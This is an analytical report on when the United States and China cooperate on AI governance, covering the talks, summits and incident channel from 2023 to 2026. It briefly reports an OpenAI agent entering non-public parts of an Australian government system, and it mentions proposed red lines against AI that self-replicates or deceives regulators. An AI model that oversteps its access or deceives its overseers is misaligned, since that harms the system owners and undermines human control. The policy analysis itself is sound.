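# When the United States and China can cooperate on AI governance, and why the conditions change

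## What counts as cooperation on AI, and who can approve or block it?

The United States and China lead the world in AI investment, research and deployment, and no arrangement for managing the risks of advanced AI can achieve much without both of them. AI first became a topic for their presidents in 2023, and the two governments have since opened talks, let them lapse and reopened them. Cooperation can range from professors comparing terminology in Dubai to a treaty that limits what either country may build, and the treaty would need the agreement of far more people in each country.

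Most of the worry concerns frontier models, which are among the most capable AI models at a given time. Some developers keep their models on their own servers, while others release open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify. Open-weight models complicate any agreement because a government can order a company to shut down a service but cannot recall a file from thousands of private computers. Export controls are government limits on selling goods or technology abroad, here mainly American limits on advanced chips for China. In *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance*, Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) trace the chip controls to 2020, during Donald Trump's first term, and count four expansions under Joe Biden. The two countries were still arguing about the controls when Trump met Xi Jinping in Shenzhen in November 2026,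 according to Ng (2026) in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*.

In this report, domestic cost means the votes, party support, legislation or standing with security officials that a leader loses by making a deal with the rival. A window is a limited period in which both governments could accept the same agreement.

### From expert exchange to binding limits

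*In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui et al., 2025) distinguishes coordination, where governments endorse a common goal but pursue it separately, from collaboration, where they do the work together. Collaboration exposes each side's people, data and methods to its rival, so more domestic agencies have a reason to object.

Expert exchange needs the least approval. Diplomats call these unofficial talks Track 2 and talks between governments Track 1. In November 2025, more than 30 Chinese and American participants met in Dubai for the latest round of a long-running series, according to *The 13th China–U.S. Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence and International Security* (2025), from Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS). They discussed how to sort AI risks into tiers, compared what each side means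 by "loss of control", and ran exercises on non-state actors and on AI systems that behave inconsistently. Colin Kahl, a former senior Pentagon official, gave remarks. Someone in his position can pass ideas to serving officials without committing them to anything. In another unofficial dialogue, the delegations agreed in October 2025 that AI poses systemic risks no country can handle alone. The National Committee on U.S.-China Relations (NCUSCR, 2026) published their nonbinding consensus text.

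Even Track 2 and academic work need some clearance. American academics may have to check foreign partners against sanctions lists and their research topic against the Commerce Department's list of controlled items. This barrier is low enough that much joint work goes ahead. Bucknall and colleagues report that China has been American researchers' largest foreign partner since 2017, while the two governments have cooperated far less.

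A government dialogue on AI needs an instruction from both countries' leaders. Biden and Xi agreed to start one near San Francisco in November 2023, according to Xinhua's *Xi, Biden agree to establish China-U.S. gov't talks on AI* (2023), and officials met in Geneva the following May. Trump and Xi agreed to another in Beijing in May 2026, which the Chinese foreign ministry confirmed in Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). The two governments announced the resulting AI Dialogue that September. Its stated purpose, according to *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026) from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, is to exchange views on risks and benefits. The US government calls it the Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue, after Trump's preferred term for AI. Exchanging views doesn't oblige either government to change what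 it does, which limits the political risk at home.

A parallel statement goes a step further, with each side affirming the same policy without making its own conduct depend on the other's. In November 2024, Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Either government could honor that regardless of what the other did, and neither had to admit inspectors. Trump and Xi may have added a second statement of this kind. In AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent describes an agreement in Shenzhen that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. This is one side's account of a conversation, and human involvement is a weaker standard than human control.

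In September 2026, the two governments agreed to establish the incident channel, a direct line for warnings about serious AI incidents. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, pointed out that it was unclear which incidents would justify using it or what each side would tell the other. Settling those questions will be harder than agreeing to the channel, because officials in each capital have to decide how much to reveal to a rival about a failure at home, and security agencies will want a say in that decision.

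Shared testing practice between the United States and China remains a plan. On 10 November 2026 Bessent said he expected the two countries to exchange best practices for evaluating advanced models before release, as quoted in The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Among allies, the American and British AI safety institutes have already run a joint testing exercise. Rivals face two difficulties. A test of whether a model could help someone build a biological or nuclear weapon may draw on secret weapons knowledge. Some safety techniques also improve performance, so a security official could reasonably ask which country would gain more from sharing. Bucknall and colleagues cite reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method that trains a model on people's judgments of its answers.

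Binding limits with verification need the most approval, and between the United States and China they exist only as proposals. Scientists in the International Dialogues on AI Safety, another Track 2 series, have proposed "red lines" against AI systems that replicate autonomously or deceive regulators. Analysts at Brookings, a Washington think tank, would begin with a shared understanding of risk and build confidence gradually before taking up red lines and release restrictions. Verification is the hard part politically because each country would have to let its rival inspect it. It can also require detailed rules. Under the Open Skies Treaty, for example, members fly unarmed surveillance aircraft over one another's territory with agreed types of sensors, and the country below may inspect the plane before it takes off. Researchers are still working out how to verify limits on AI. Bucknall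 and colleagues rate that research as one of the more suitable things for rivals to do together, but this does not mean the limits themselves are within reach.

### Who decides in Washington

Acting alone, an American president can approve a dialogue, a parallel statement or an incident channel. The president can also conclude an executive agreement, a commitment to another government that does not go to the Senate as a treaty, if it stays within the president's existing powers. The September 2026 deal was less formal than an executive agreement and did not require a vote in Congress. As the summit closed, Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) wrote in *Before the first AI crisis* that it had produced no formal AI agreement. Late that night the White House released a fact sheet announcing the dialogue and the channel, and Beijing published its own list.

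When a president acts alone, a successor can reverse the decision without anyone else's approval. In domestic policy, for example, Trump rescinded Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which called for testing systems before deployment. Siddiqui and colleagues had relied heavily on the order in comparing the two countries' policies, and had to add a note to their paper saying it had been rescinded. They still find a good deal of continuity between the administrations, including chip controls and some willingness to talk to Beijing.

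A treaty is more durable but much harder to get. It needs the support of two thirds of the senators voting, so 34 of the 100 can block it. Binding limits on AI development would probably need either a treaty or an ordinary act of Congress, since a president would want clear legal authority to compel private companies to comply.

Congress also has two powers it can use against a president who never asks for its approval. It writes the export-control statutes, so it can remove the discretion a president might want when bargaining over chips, and it controls federal spending.

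Congress can block cooperation with China through its control of federal spending, as the Wolf Amendment shows. In 2011 Congress barred NASA and the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy from spending federal funds to collaborate or coordinate bilaterally with China or any Chinese-owned company, unless a later law specifically allowed it. The ban also covered planning such work and hosting official Chinese visitors at NASA facilities. Representative Frank Wolf and like-minded members attached it to a spending bill, and Congress has renewed it in annual spending acts ever since, under presidents of both parties, without its supporters having to win a new argument about space policy.

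Officials have applied the Wolf Amendment more broadly than its text requires. In 2013 officials at a NASA center barred Chinese nationals from a conference on the Kepler space telescope, and some American scientists boycotted the meeting. Wolf then wrote to NASA's head that the law covered bilateral dealings with the Chinese government and Chinese companies, and that the conference was multilateral. NASA reversed the ban. The law does allow some bilateral cooperation, but under strict conditions. In 2019 NASA used one of its orbiters to observe a Chinese lander on the far side of the Moon, after certifying to Congress that the work risked no transfer of sensitive technology and involved no knowing contact with officials directly implicated in human rights violations. When China brought back rocks from the far side in 2024, American scientists again faced the certification requirement.

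A similar rider on AI could stop safety work without mentioning safety. If it forbade the Treasury or the Commerce Department to spend money coordinating with China on AI, the incident channel would have no American staff. Officials might still be able to coordinate in multilateral meetings, since the 2011 wording restricted bilateral contact but not those meetings.

### Who decides in Beijing

Under China's formal rules, the State Council, the government's cabinet, concludes treaties, and the standing committee of the national legislature approves the important ones. But the Communist Party's top leaders, above all Xi, make the real decision beforehand. Xi heads the Party, the state and the commission that commands the armed forces. The Party also sets the direction for domestic AI policy. A 2024 Central Committee resolution called for oversight systems to ensure the safety of AI, and ministries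 work from documents like this one.

Several Chinese bodies below the leadership have a stake in AI cooperation. The foreign ministry handles summit diplomacy. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* lists the science ministry, the National Development and Reform Commission (the main economic planning body), the Cyberspace Administration and the industry ministry among the supporting agencies in the earlier AI dialogue. The National Security Council and the State Department led the American side.

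By 2026, the two countries' trade negotiators had become the main coordinators on AI issues, according to an analysis from Fudan University in Shanghai that cited Reuters and predicted the AI talks would lean toward trade after the May summit. In September, China's commerce ministry announced that the first AI dialogue had taken place within the trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Negotiators who also handle tariffs and chips have more to bargain with, but also more reasons to postpone AI questions.

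The military is a separate case, because a promise from the commerce ministry about AI incidents does not obviously commit the armed forces to answer a call. China's official list of the September outcomes puts the AI Dialogue and the incident channel together as the seventh of eight numbered items. A planned memorandum on crisis communication, which the two militaries agree to conclude "as soon as possible", appears after the list.

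Outsiders see very little of how these Chinese bodies reach a position. The leadership publishes no record of its debates on such a deal, and China has no counterpart to a hostile Senate hearing. An official list of agencies shows the outcome, but not whether an agency objected or what it received for giving way. So analysts work from indirect signs, such as which ministry makes an announcement and who sits in the delegation. Geopolitechs infers from the earlier talks that Beijing valued them partly because they supported the wider relationship, much like past climate dialogues. That is plausible, but the same list of agencies would fit other motives, and accounts of factions in Beijing rest on similar evidence. Washington is not fully transparent either. According to Bucknall and colleagues, the way governments weigh the risks of cooperating with a rival is generally opaque. But American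 opponents tend to act in the open, often after a deal is public, whereas Chinese objections have probably changed or stopped a proposal before anyone abroad hears of it.

### Shared worries and uneven willingness

The United States and China both signed the Bletchley Declaration at the first AI Safety Summit in 2023, acknowledging that AI could cause catastrophic harm through misuse or loss of control. The next year, China co-sponsored an American-led United Nations resolution on safe AI. Declarations for foreign audiences require little commitment, so Siddiqui and colleagues left them out and looked at what officials and companies in each country said at home. They coded 44 policy and corporate documents in the original languages and found at least moderate overlap on every major category of risk they tracked except privacy.

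The result is decent evidence that, in 2024 at least, the two countries were worried about many of the same things, but it has limits. The researchers collected the documents in April 2024, used about twice as many Chinese sources as American ones, and settled coding disagreements by discussion, without a formal reliability test. Some of the American evidence for the overlap came from the Biden order that Trump later rescinded.

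A shared view of the danger cannot by itself explain when the two governments cooperate or what they agree to. After the Geneva meeting of May 2024, the official AI dialogue stopped for more than two years. Xiao (2026), in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, called this gap remarkable given the pace of the technology and the growing number of incidents. In 2026 the leaders agreed to a dialogue in May and to an incident channel in September. Trump accepted the channel but, according to The Straits Times, said he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership.

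## What did the two governments agree from 2023 to 2025, and why did progress stop?

Between November 2023 and October 2025, the United States and China joined a multilateral declaration on AI risk, held one round of official talks and issued matching statements about nuclear weapons. Donald Trump's return to office explains only part of the long silence that followed, because the two governments had already failed to arrange a second round of talks under Joe Biden.

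### Bletchley and Woodside, November 2023

Britain hosted the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. Twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, and the European Union joined *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (UK government, 2023). The signatories warned of catastrophic harm and said they were especially concerned about cybersecurity and biotechnology. They promised to build a shared scientific understanding of the risks, but each country would write its own policies, which could differ. The United States and China took on no duties toward each other.

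Two weeks before the summit, the US Commerce Department tightened its controls on advanced chips for China. *Why China's Involvement in the U.K. AI Safety Summit Was So Significant* (Henshall, 2023) describes an awkward opening, where Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo shared the stage with Wu Zhaohui, China's vice minister of science and technology. Wu told the audience that all nations have the right to develop and use AI. Bill Drexel, an analyst at a Washington think tank, took this as a reference to the chip controls. He thought it was a mistake to conclude from the summit that the two countries were coming together on AI. Liz Truss, the former British prime minister, had also criticized her successor, Rishi Sunak, for inviting China.

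China took less part in the summit as the discussions became more practical. On the second day, a smaller group of governments and companies issued a statement on testing AI models. The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023) names the United States among them but not China. The Japan Times (2023) reported that Beijing said Wu had attended that day's ministerial meeting, although Britain had not listed China as a participant.

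Biden and Xi Jinping met two weeks later at Woodside, near San Francisco. According to the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2023), they affirmed the need to address the risks of advanced AI and "improve AI safety through U.S.-China government talks". The long readout had only that one sentence on AI. The meeting was mainly meant to steady a bad relationship, and its larger results were renewed high-level military communication and renewed cooperation against fentanyl. A commentary from the Carnegie Endowment (2023) called the AI result modest and noted that China's summary was vaguer, listing AI alongside other subjects for cooperation.

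Senator Edward Markey and Representative Ted Lieu, both Democrats, wanted to go further and were promoting a bill to keep a human in the decision to launch nuclear weapons. The Washington Times (2023) reported that four Republican representatives supported it. Biden and Xi did not publicly take up the idea until a year later.

### The Geneva talks, May 2024

The two governments held the AI talks agreed at Woodside six months later, in Geneva on 14 May 2024. Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, and China's foreign minister, Wang Yi, had worked on the plans in Bangkok that January, according to the White House's *Background Press Call on Administration Travel to China* (2024).

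American officials had lowered expectations beforehand. One told reporters that the talks would not aim at "any particular deliverables" (Nextgov, *US, China to meet on AI risks*, 2024). An official quoted in CNBC Africa's *US, China meet in Geneva to discuss AI risks* ruled out technical collaboration and joint research on frontier AI, and said American technology protection policies were "not up for negotiation". Those policies included the chip controls, the subject Beijing most wanted to discuss.

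The governments issued no joint statement, and each published its own account. Both described the discussion as constructive and said that AI brings opportunities and risks, but the accounts otherwise overlap little. In the White House's *Statement by NSC Spokesperson Adrienne Watson on the U.S.-PRC Talks on AI* (2024), the Americans said they had raised concerns about the misuse of AI, "including by the PRC", but didn't specify the misuse. In their account, which Geopolitechs translated, the Chinese called for the United Nations to lead on global AI governance and recorded a stern protest against American restrictions.

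### Why Geneva disappointed

One explanation, given by Mark MacCarthy and Carl Schonander for Brookings in July 2026, is that Washington sent technical experts while Beijing sent political and foreign-policy officials, so the conversation moved from AI risks to political and trade complaints. Some evidence supports this. Yang Tao, who led the Chinese side, ran the foreign ministry's department for North America and Oceania, and Geopolitechs pointed out soon after the meeting that a different department, responsible for arms control, handled China's negotiations on global AI governance. That fits the idea that Beijing valued the talks partly for the wider relationship.

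The official lists don't fit the contrast well, though. China's delegation also included its technical ministries and the regulator that supervises the assessment of Chinese chatbots. Tarun Chhabra and Seth Center, who led the American delegation, held policy posts at the National Security Council and the State Department. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* argues that both governments relied on generalists and that the Geneva meeting badly lacked technical expertise. Neither government published a full list of names, so outsiders cannot tell how many participants had ever tested a model. MacCarthy and Schonander also say the meeting focused on military uses of AI, which neither official account mentions.

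Ryan Hass, a former American official who now directs the China center at Brookings, blames poor preparation. In the Brookings podcast *From Geneva* (2026), he calls the talks "shambolic" and says the two sides arrived with different expectations about the agenda and the likely results. China-US Focus (2024), however, described months of preparation. Both could be right if officials spent those months arranging the meeting without agreeing on its purpose. Even with more preparation, the two sides would still have disagreed over chip restrictions, which China wanted to discuss and Washington had announced it would not bargain over.

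The chip dispute has the most evidence behind it, including what American officials said before the meeting and what China published afterward. Sullivan later gave a similar account in *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026), which reports that the Chinese delegation treated runaway AI as an almost theoretical concern and quickly turned to export controls. He argued that Beijing naturally regards any American proposal to limit a capability as "a trap". Sullivan is an interested party, but Chinese specialists were voicing the same suspicion. Geopolitechs, whose author had attended several expert discussions that spring, reported that most Chinese participants were more worried about China's right to develop AI than about the extreme risks that concerned the Americans.

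The United States also had a grievance, its complaint about misuse, and Geopolitechs suggested that US officials needed to raise it for their domestic audience before an election. If China had sent more engineers, the discussion of AI risks might have improved, but engineers could not have settled either side's complaint. The makeup of the Chinese delegation looks more like a sign of how Beijing saw the talks than the reason they went badly.

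The two governments remained open to more talks after Geneva. When Sullivan visited Beijing that August, he told reporters that the two sides had discussed work toward another round, according to the White House's *National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan's News Conference in Beijing, China* (2024). According to the Chinese version in China Daily, the second round would take place "at an appropriate time". It had not taken place when Biden left office five months later.

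### The Lima statement, November 2024

Biden and Xi met for the last time as presidents in Lima, Peru, on 16 November 2024, eleven days after Trump won the American election. The White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024) says they agreed that humans, not AI, should keep control of any decision to use nuclear weapons. They also called for prudence and responsibility in developing military AI. Sullivan said the two countries had never made the nuclear statement before.

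China's first account of the meeting, the Foreign Ministry's *President Xi Jinping Meets with U.S. President Joe Biden in Lima* (2024), also includes the nuclear commitment but omits military AI and the need to address AI risks. The ministry's *An Overview of the Meeting Between Chinese and US Presidents in Lima* (2024), published a few hours later, adds both points in wording close to the American text. By the end of the day, the two governments had published nearly the same language, though they had signed no joint document.

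The commitment covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons, which leaves room for AI in early warning, intelligence analysis or target planning. Commentators often describe it as broader, and some say the two countries agreed to keep AI out of nuclear command and control. An AI system that gave a president a false warning of attack could influence the decision without breaking the pledge. Sun Chenghao, a Chinese scholar who favors building on Lima, considers a complete ban on AI in nuclear command systems unrealistic. In *How China and the U.S. Can Expand Artificial Intelligence Cooperation* (2026), he proposes, as the next step, breaking nuclear decision-making into stages and looking for the risks at each one.

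### Why the two governments could agree at Lima

R. David Edelman, a former White House official, gives much of the credit to unofficial dialogue. In an essay for Brookings' *How will AI influence US-China relations in the next 5 years?*, he recalls that serious defense officials in each capital had suspected the other country of giving AI a role in, or close to, nuclear launch decisions. Experts outside government kept discussing the problem when there were no formal talks, and diplomats later took it up. Edelman took part in one such dialogue, between Brookings and Tsinghua University, so he knows the work firsthand but is also inclined to think it mattered.

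Others were discussing human control over nuclear weapons before Lima. RSIS's *Parsing the Inaugural China-US AI Talks* (2024), published in Singapore a week after Geneva, proposed it as a subject for future talks. Unofficial work can help explain why a usable idea was available, but it explains less about the timing, because the Brookings-Tsinghua dialogue had been running since about 2019 and the presidents had met at Woodside without reaching this agreement.

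The Lima statement's topic was also narrow and separate from the chip dispute. Xi complained about American technology restrictions at Lima too, and Biden defended them, but they could agree on nuclear weapons because neither had to concede anything on chips. The Geneva talks had covered the risks of advanced AI in general, where almost any proposed limit could look to Beijing like another way of holding China back. The Lima statement came from a meeting of political leaders, which is also evidence against blaming political officials for the failure at Geneva.

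The pledge also required little of either government, because neither seems to have wanted to let a machine decide whether to use nuclear weapons. In May 2024 Paul Dean, a State Department arms-control official, publicly invited China and Russia to match an existing American, British and French commitment to human control. MacCarthy and Schonander conclude that each country adopted the policy for its own reasons and that only the timing and setting of the announcement needed negotiation. The evidence about China's intentions is weaker, because China says little in public about its nuclear command. But in the White House's *On the Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan* (2024), Sullivan told reporters that he saw no imminent risk of anyone giving AI control of nuclear weapons, and he described the pledge as a place to start.

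Little besides the date of the deal suggests that Biden had been holding back until he no longer had to face the voters. The American government had asked for the commitment six months before the election, and the congressional bill on the subject had some Republican support.

Beijing was the side that changed its position. GZERO Media's *China says no to AI-powered nukes* notes that China had reportedly resisted nuclear arms talks for months. A reporter also told Sullivan that China had refused that autumn to sign a text from a meeting in Seoul opposing the use of AI in nuclear launches, and asked what had changed. Sullivan said the reporter would have to ask the Chinese. Xi may have wanted a positive step on record before Trump took office. Both Chinese accounts of Lima stress a stable transition, and one says Xi was ready to work with Biden's successor. Beijing may also have preferred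 a bilateral statement between two leaders to a text drafted by a larger group. There is no direct evidence for either explanation.

The best-supported explanation for Lima is therefore that agreement was possible because the pledge required no change in either country's policy and avoided the argument over chips. Unofficial experts probably helped prepare it. These factors don't explain why Beijing accepted in November 2024 and not earlier.

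### The American turn in 2025

Sullivan told reporters that night that he had no assurance Trump would carry the Lima statement forward. He later said he had urged Trump's team during the transition to continue the AI dialogue. The new administration did not continue it in its first year.

The Trump administration soon made clear that it saw international AI diplomacy differently. In February 2025, governments met in Paris for the AI Action Summit, a successor to the Bletchley summit, where Britain had limited China's role on the second day. Vice President JD Vance told them he had come to talk about AI's opportunities, not its safety. He warned European governments against excessive regulation and cautioned against technology partnerships with authoritarian governments. China was among about 60 signatories of the summit's statement on inclusive and sustainable AI, but the United States and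 Britain declined to sign.

The Paris refusal is weak evidence of the administration's view of catastrophic risk, because the statement dealt largely with other subjects, such as access and sustainability. The administration's AI Action Plan, *Winning the Race*, published that July, shows its priorities more clearly. *U.S.-China AI Cooperation Under Trump 2.0* (Werbach, 2025) contrasts the plan with Biden's approach. Biden's officials treated AI as a race the United States could lead without necessarily winning, which left room to work with China on shared dangers. Trump's officials thought the United States could and should win. The plan called for exporting American AI to allies, enforcing chip controls more tightly and countering Chinese influence in international bodies, but it did not propose talks with Beijing. Three days after its release, Premier Li Qiang proposed a global AI cooperation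 organization at a conference in Shanghai.

But the administration kept some of the earlier safety work. Werbach observed that federal efforts narrowed to cybersecurity and alignment (whether AI systems do what their makers intend) because officials still recognized that failures there could be catastrophic. The plan also supported government testing of frontier models for national security risks. Werbach thought cooperation on frontier safety remained possible under both presidents, and that the two countries might be closer than they appeared.

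Asia Society says the Geneva channel did not survive the change of president primarily because diplomats and National Security Council staff ran it, rather than institutions able to evaluate frontier models. Such officials usually leave or change jobs with an administration, and the State Department envoy's position disappeared as well. A permanent technical office might have kept some contact going, but its career staff could hardly have continued official talks with China against the wishes of the White House. When the leaders revived the idea in 2026, Asia Society found that both governments still lacked the institutions it considers necessary. Weak institutions made the dialogue easy to drop, but the more likely reason it did not resume in 2025 is that no instruction came from the top.

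Even that cannot explain why Biden didn't get the second round of talks he wanted in the last months of 2024. The record of that period is thin. Washington said it was working toward more talks, and Beijing set no date. After Geneva, the Chinese government had little reason to return quickly to talks that excluded chips. From the summer onward, it also had to consider who might be president in January, and by late 2024 it had very little to lose by waiting.

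### Busan, October 2025

Trump and Xi met in Busan, South Korea, on 30 October 2025, for the first time in Trump's second term. The meeting was mainly about a trade truce after months of tariffs and export restrictions. Sun writes that both sides said afterward they would continue to advance mutually beneficial cooperation in AI. Sun takes this as a sign that both Republicans and Democrats accept the need to engage China on AI.

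The official accounts support that reading less strongly. In Beijing's version, Xi named AI only as one of several promising areas for cooperation, along with telecom fraud, money laundering and infectious disease. The White House fact sheet, published two days later, covered fentanyl, rare earths, soybeans and tariffs but announced nothing on AI cooperation. The interest in AI was therefore clearer on the Chinese side.

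The Busan meeting restored regular contact between the two leaders, who planned to visit each other's countries in 2026. That mattered for AI because both the Geneva talks and the Lima statement had come out of meetings between presidents. But the leaders announced no delegation, agenda or date for AI talks, and neither government reported that the leaders had reaffirmed the Lima pledge. They did not agree to resume an official dialogue until Trump went to Beijing in May 2026.

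## Why did AI talks return in 2026, and what have they produced?

Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Beijing in May 2026, in Washington in September and in Shenzhen in November, and they discussed AI each time. There is more public evidence of how this period of cooperation began than there is for any earlier one. By early December the two governments had a dialogue and a plan for an incident channel. They may also have an understanding about military AI, but only the American side has described it.

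### Claude Mythos changes the conversation

In April 2026 Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, announced Claude Mythos and restricted who could use it, mainly because of cybersecurity concerns. A model that is very good at finding software flaws can help defenders repair them or attackers exploit them, so it matters who gets access first.

Washington's first reaction was pride. The Miami Herald's *Bessent calls Anthropic's Mythos a breakthrough in China AI race* reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent praised the model that month as a revolutionary step that would keep America ahead of China. He dismissed a question suggesting that China was catching up quickly. Anthropic had clashed with the government over military uses of its technology, so it could not count on such praise.

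A month later, in an interview broadcast during the Beijing summit, Bessent described a danger that the two countries shared. He said they would set up a protocol of best practices to keep non-state actors from exploiting the most powerful models (Lawder, 2026, *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*). But he also called it "of utmost importance" to stay ahead of China, and said Beijing wanted to discuss guardrails only because the United States was in the lead.

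Chinese officials at first treated Mythos as American hype or as a pretext for denying China access, writes Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute in *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, a DigiChina forum of specialists published the week after the May summit. According to Lee, they then began to worry that American companies would build powerful cyber tools and keep them from China, while Chinese telecom networks, infrastructure and logistics remained exposed to attack.

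On this account, Beijing was afraid of being harmed by someone else's model rather than of losing control of its own. That fear gave China a reason to discuss misuse, cyberattacks that escalate and crisis communication without accepting any limit on Chinese development. Lee expects Beijing to write rules for AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) while speeding up their deployment, because it also sees them as a chance to leap ahead.

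The evidence for this shift is reasonable but limited. Paul Triolo, another contributor to the forum, agrees that Mythos made both governments more concerned, but he and Lee belong to the same research center. Neither quotes a Chinese official describing a change of mind.

The old suspicion also persisted into September, when the heads of several American AI companies called for stricter regulation of frontier development. Chinese leaders and state-backed media called warnings from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, "fearmongering" designed to give the United States an advantage, according to ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). Trump called fears of an existential threat from AI a "sick conspiracy" designed to help China. Despite these suspicions, the two governments announced a dialogue that month.

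In June, between the first two summits, the United States issued an export order covering access to two of Anthropic's models, Fable and Mythos. Earlier American controls had mainly concerned chips. The order fits the fear Lee had described a month before, that China would face powerful models it could not use for its own defense. The two governments still agreed to more talks in September.

### Beijing, May 2026

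Trump left Beijing on 15 May after a two-day summit and told reporters on Air Force One that he and Xi had discussed AI guardrails and "talked about possibly working together" on them. When a reporter asked what kind, he answered "standard guardrails that we talk about all the time", as quoted in The Next Web's *Trump leaves Beijing saying he and Xi talked AI guardrails*. The two governments had never publicly agreed on what such guardrails would cover.

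The leaders signed no agreement on AI. They agreed to open a dialogue but set no schedule and named no working group. Public discussion centered on trade and on sales of Nvidia's H200 chip. According to The Next Web, the two sides discussed autonomous weapons, technology with both civilian and military uses, and the misuse of models only in outline.

Neither government has published a protocol like the one Bessent described, and the AI passages they released in September do not mention one. By November, Bessent was describing the exchange of best practices as something he expected to happen. Some news aggregators have nevertheless reported that the summit produced an AI pact, perhaps because Bessent had earlier spoken as if the two sides had already agreed on the protocol.

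### Washington, September 2026

Most of the work for the September summit took place four days earlier in New York, where Bessent met China's vice premier, He Lifeng, at JPMorgan Chase's headquarters on Sunday 20 September. According to ChinaTechNews' *US, China open high-level talks ahead of Trump-Xi summit* (2026), the main topic was a trade truce due to expire on 10 November, and the agenda also included critical minerals and AI. Berkowitz reports that Bessent concentrated on creating the incident channel.

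China's commerce ministry called this meeting, led by He and Bessent, the first AI dialogue between the two countries, according to CCTV News' *商务部：中美双方就人工智能进行了首次对话*. That description leaves out the Geneva talks of 2024. Counting this meeting as the first also explains why both governments later announced the creation of a dialogue and, in the next sentence, gave a date for its "next" exchange.

ChinaTechNews quotes the AI passages in the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026) and in China's official list. The two passages are nearly the same length and follow the same order.

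| Subject | American text | Chinese text |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" |
| Purpose | To exchange views on risks and benefits related to SI | To exchange views on risks and benefits related to AI |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Channel | For "SI incidents" | For "AI incidents" |

The texts are so close that officials seem to have negotiated the wording and let each side insert its own term. The White House also said the two sides had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", but China's text doesn't support that claim, and Chinese officials have kept saying "AI". Beijing seems willing to translate Trump's term without adopting it. *习近平会见美国总统特朗普* (Yang and Wang, 2026), a November report in Chinese on the Shenzhen meeting, used the Chinese for "super intelligence" when reporting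 Trump's remarks and the ordinary word for AI when reporting Xi's.

The difference probably matters little for now. But neither text defines "SI incident" or "AI incident", and many researchers use "superintelligence" for future systems that far exceed human abilities. If a later administration adopted that meaning, SI incidents could be much rarer than AI incidents.

Chinese officials also limited the dialogue's purpose. When a reporter asked whether it would be a sufficient framework for governing AI worldwide, foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said the United Nations should be the main channel, according to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026). He described the talks with Washington as part of a "constructive China-U.S. relationship of strategic stability", the phrase the two leaders have adopted for their overall relations.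 China had become more willing to discuss AI with Washington since Geneva, but had not changed its view of who should write the global rules.

CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported that the summit produced no major breakthroughs, though analysts valued the new working groups as a way to stop disputes from escalating. That assessment fits the AI outcome. The dialogue roughly restored what Biden and Xi had created in 2023, with more senior officials in charge, and the incident channel was new.

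### What nobody has specified about the incident channel

So far, the two governments have only agreed to set up the incident channel, which reporters have compared to the Cold War "red telephone". As of 17 November, officials had not publicly specified which incidents count, who would staff the line, or what a government should do after receiving a warning, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). Bessent has said only that each government should be able to notify the other quickly of a serious incident involving its models.

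These details would matter if an American company's AI agent entered non-public parts of a Chinese ministry's computer systems, as an OpenAI agent did with an Australian government health-statistics service in June 2026. The American government might not know about the intrusion until the company reported it. Once officials knew, they would have to decide whether it was serious enough to tell Beijing, and whether to call within hours or wait until they understood what had happened. Chinese officials would need a way to judge whether the American explanation was true. If they received no warning, or didn't believe it, the intrusion would look like espionage.

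Christopher LaRoche warned in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, as EconoTimes reports, that the United States or China could mistake a technical failure for an attack because they have no shared criteria for when an incident requires notification and no common understanding of how to respond.

The United States and the Soviet Union set up their hotline in 1963, but had no rules for using it in an accident until 1971. That year they signed a separate agreement naming events each side had to report at once, such as an unexplained incident that might involve the detonation of a nuclear weapon. Such a list would be harder to write for AI, because a nuclear detonation is unmistakable, while officials may argue for weeks about whether an AI agent caused a breach and whether anyone told it to.

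Kyle Chan, a fellow at Brookings, suggests that the two countries could begin by exchanging limited, non-sensitive technical information, though Chan warns that distrust could slow even that. The channel could still be useful before anyone settles the details, because it would give governments a place to send urgent messages. But a hotline without agreed duties depends on the goodwill of whoever is in office when something goes wrong.

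### Bessent's speech of 10 November

Bessent gave the fullest American account of the dialogue's purpose on 10 November, in a speech to the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations in New York. He said the talks should guard against shared risks and "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", as quoted by The Straits Times. Besides the testing of advanced models before release, he expected the two sides to exchange best practices "for keeping human judgment firmly in command of this technology". He told the audience to "harbor no illusions" about the differences between the countries.

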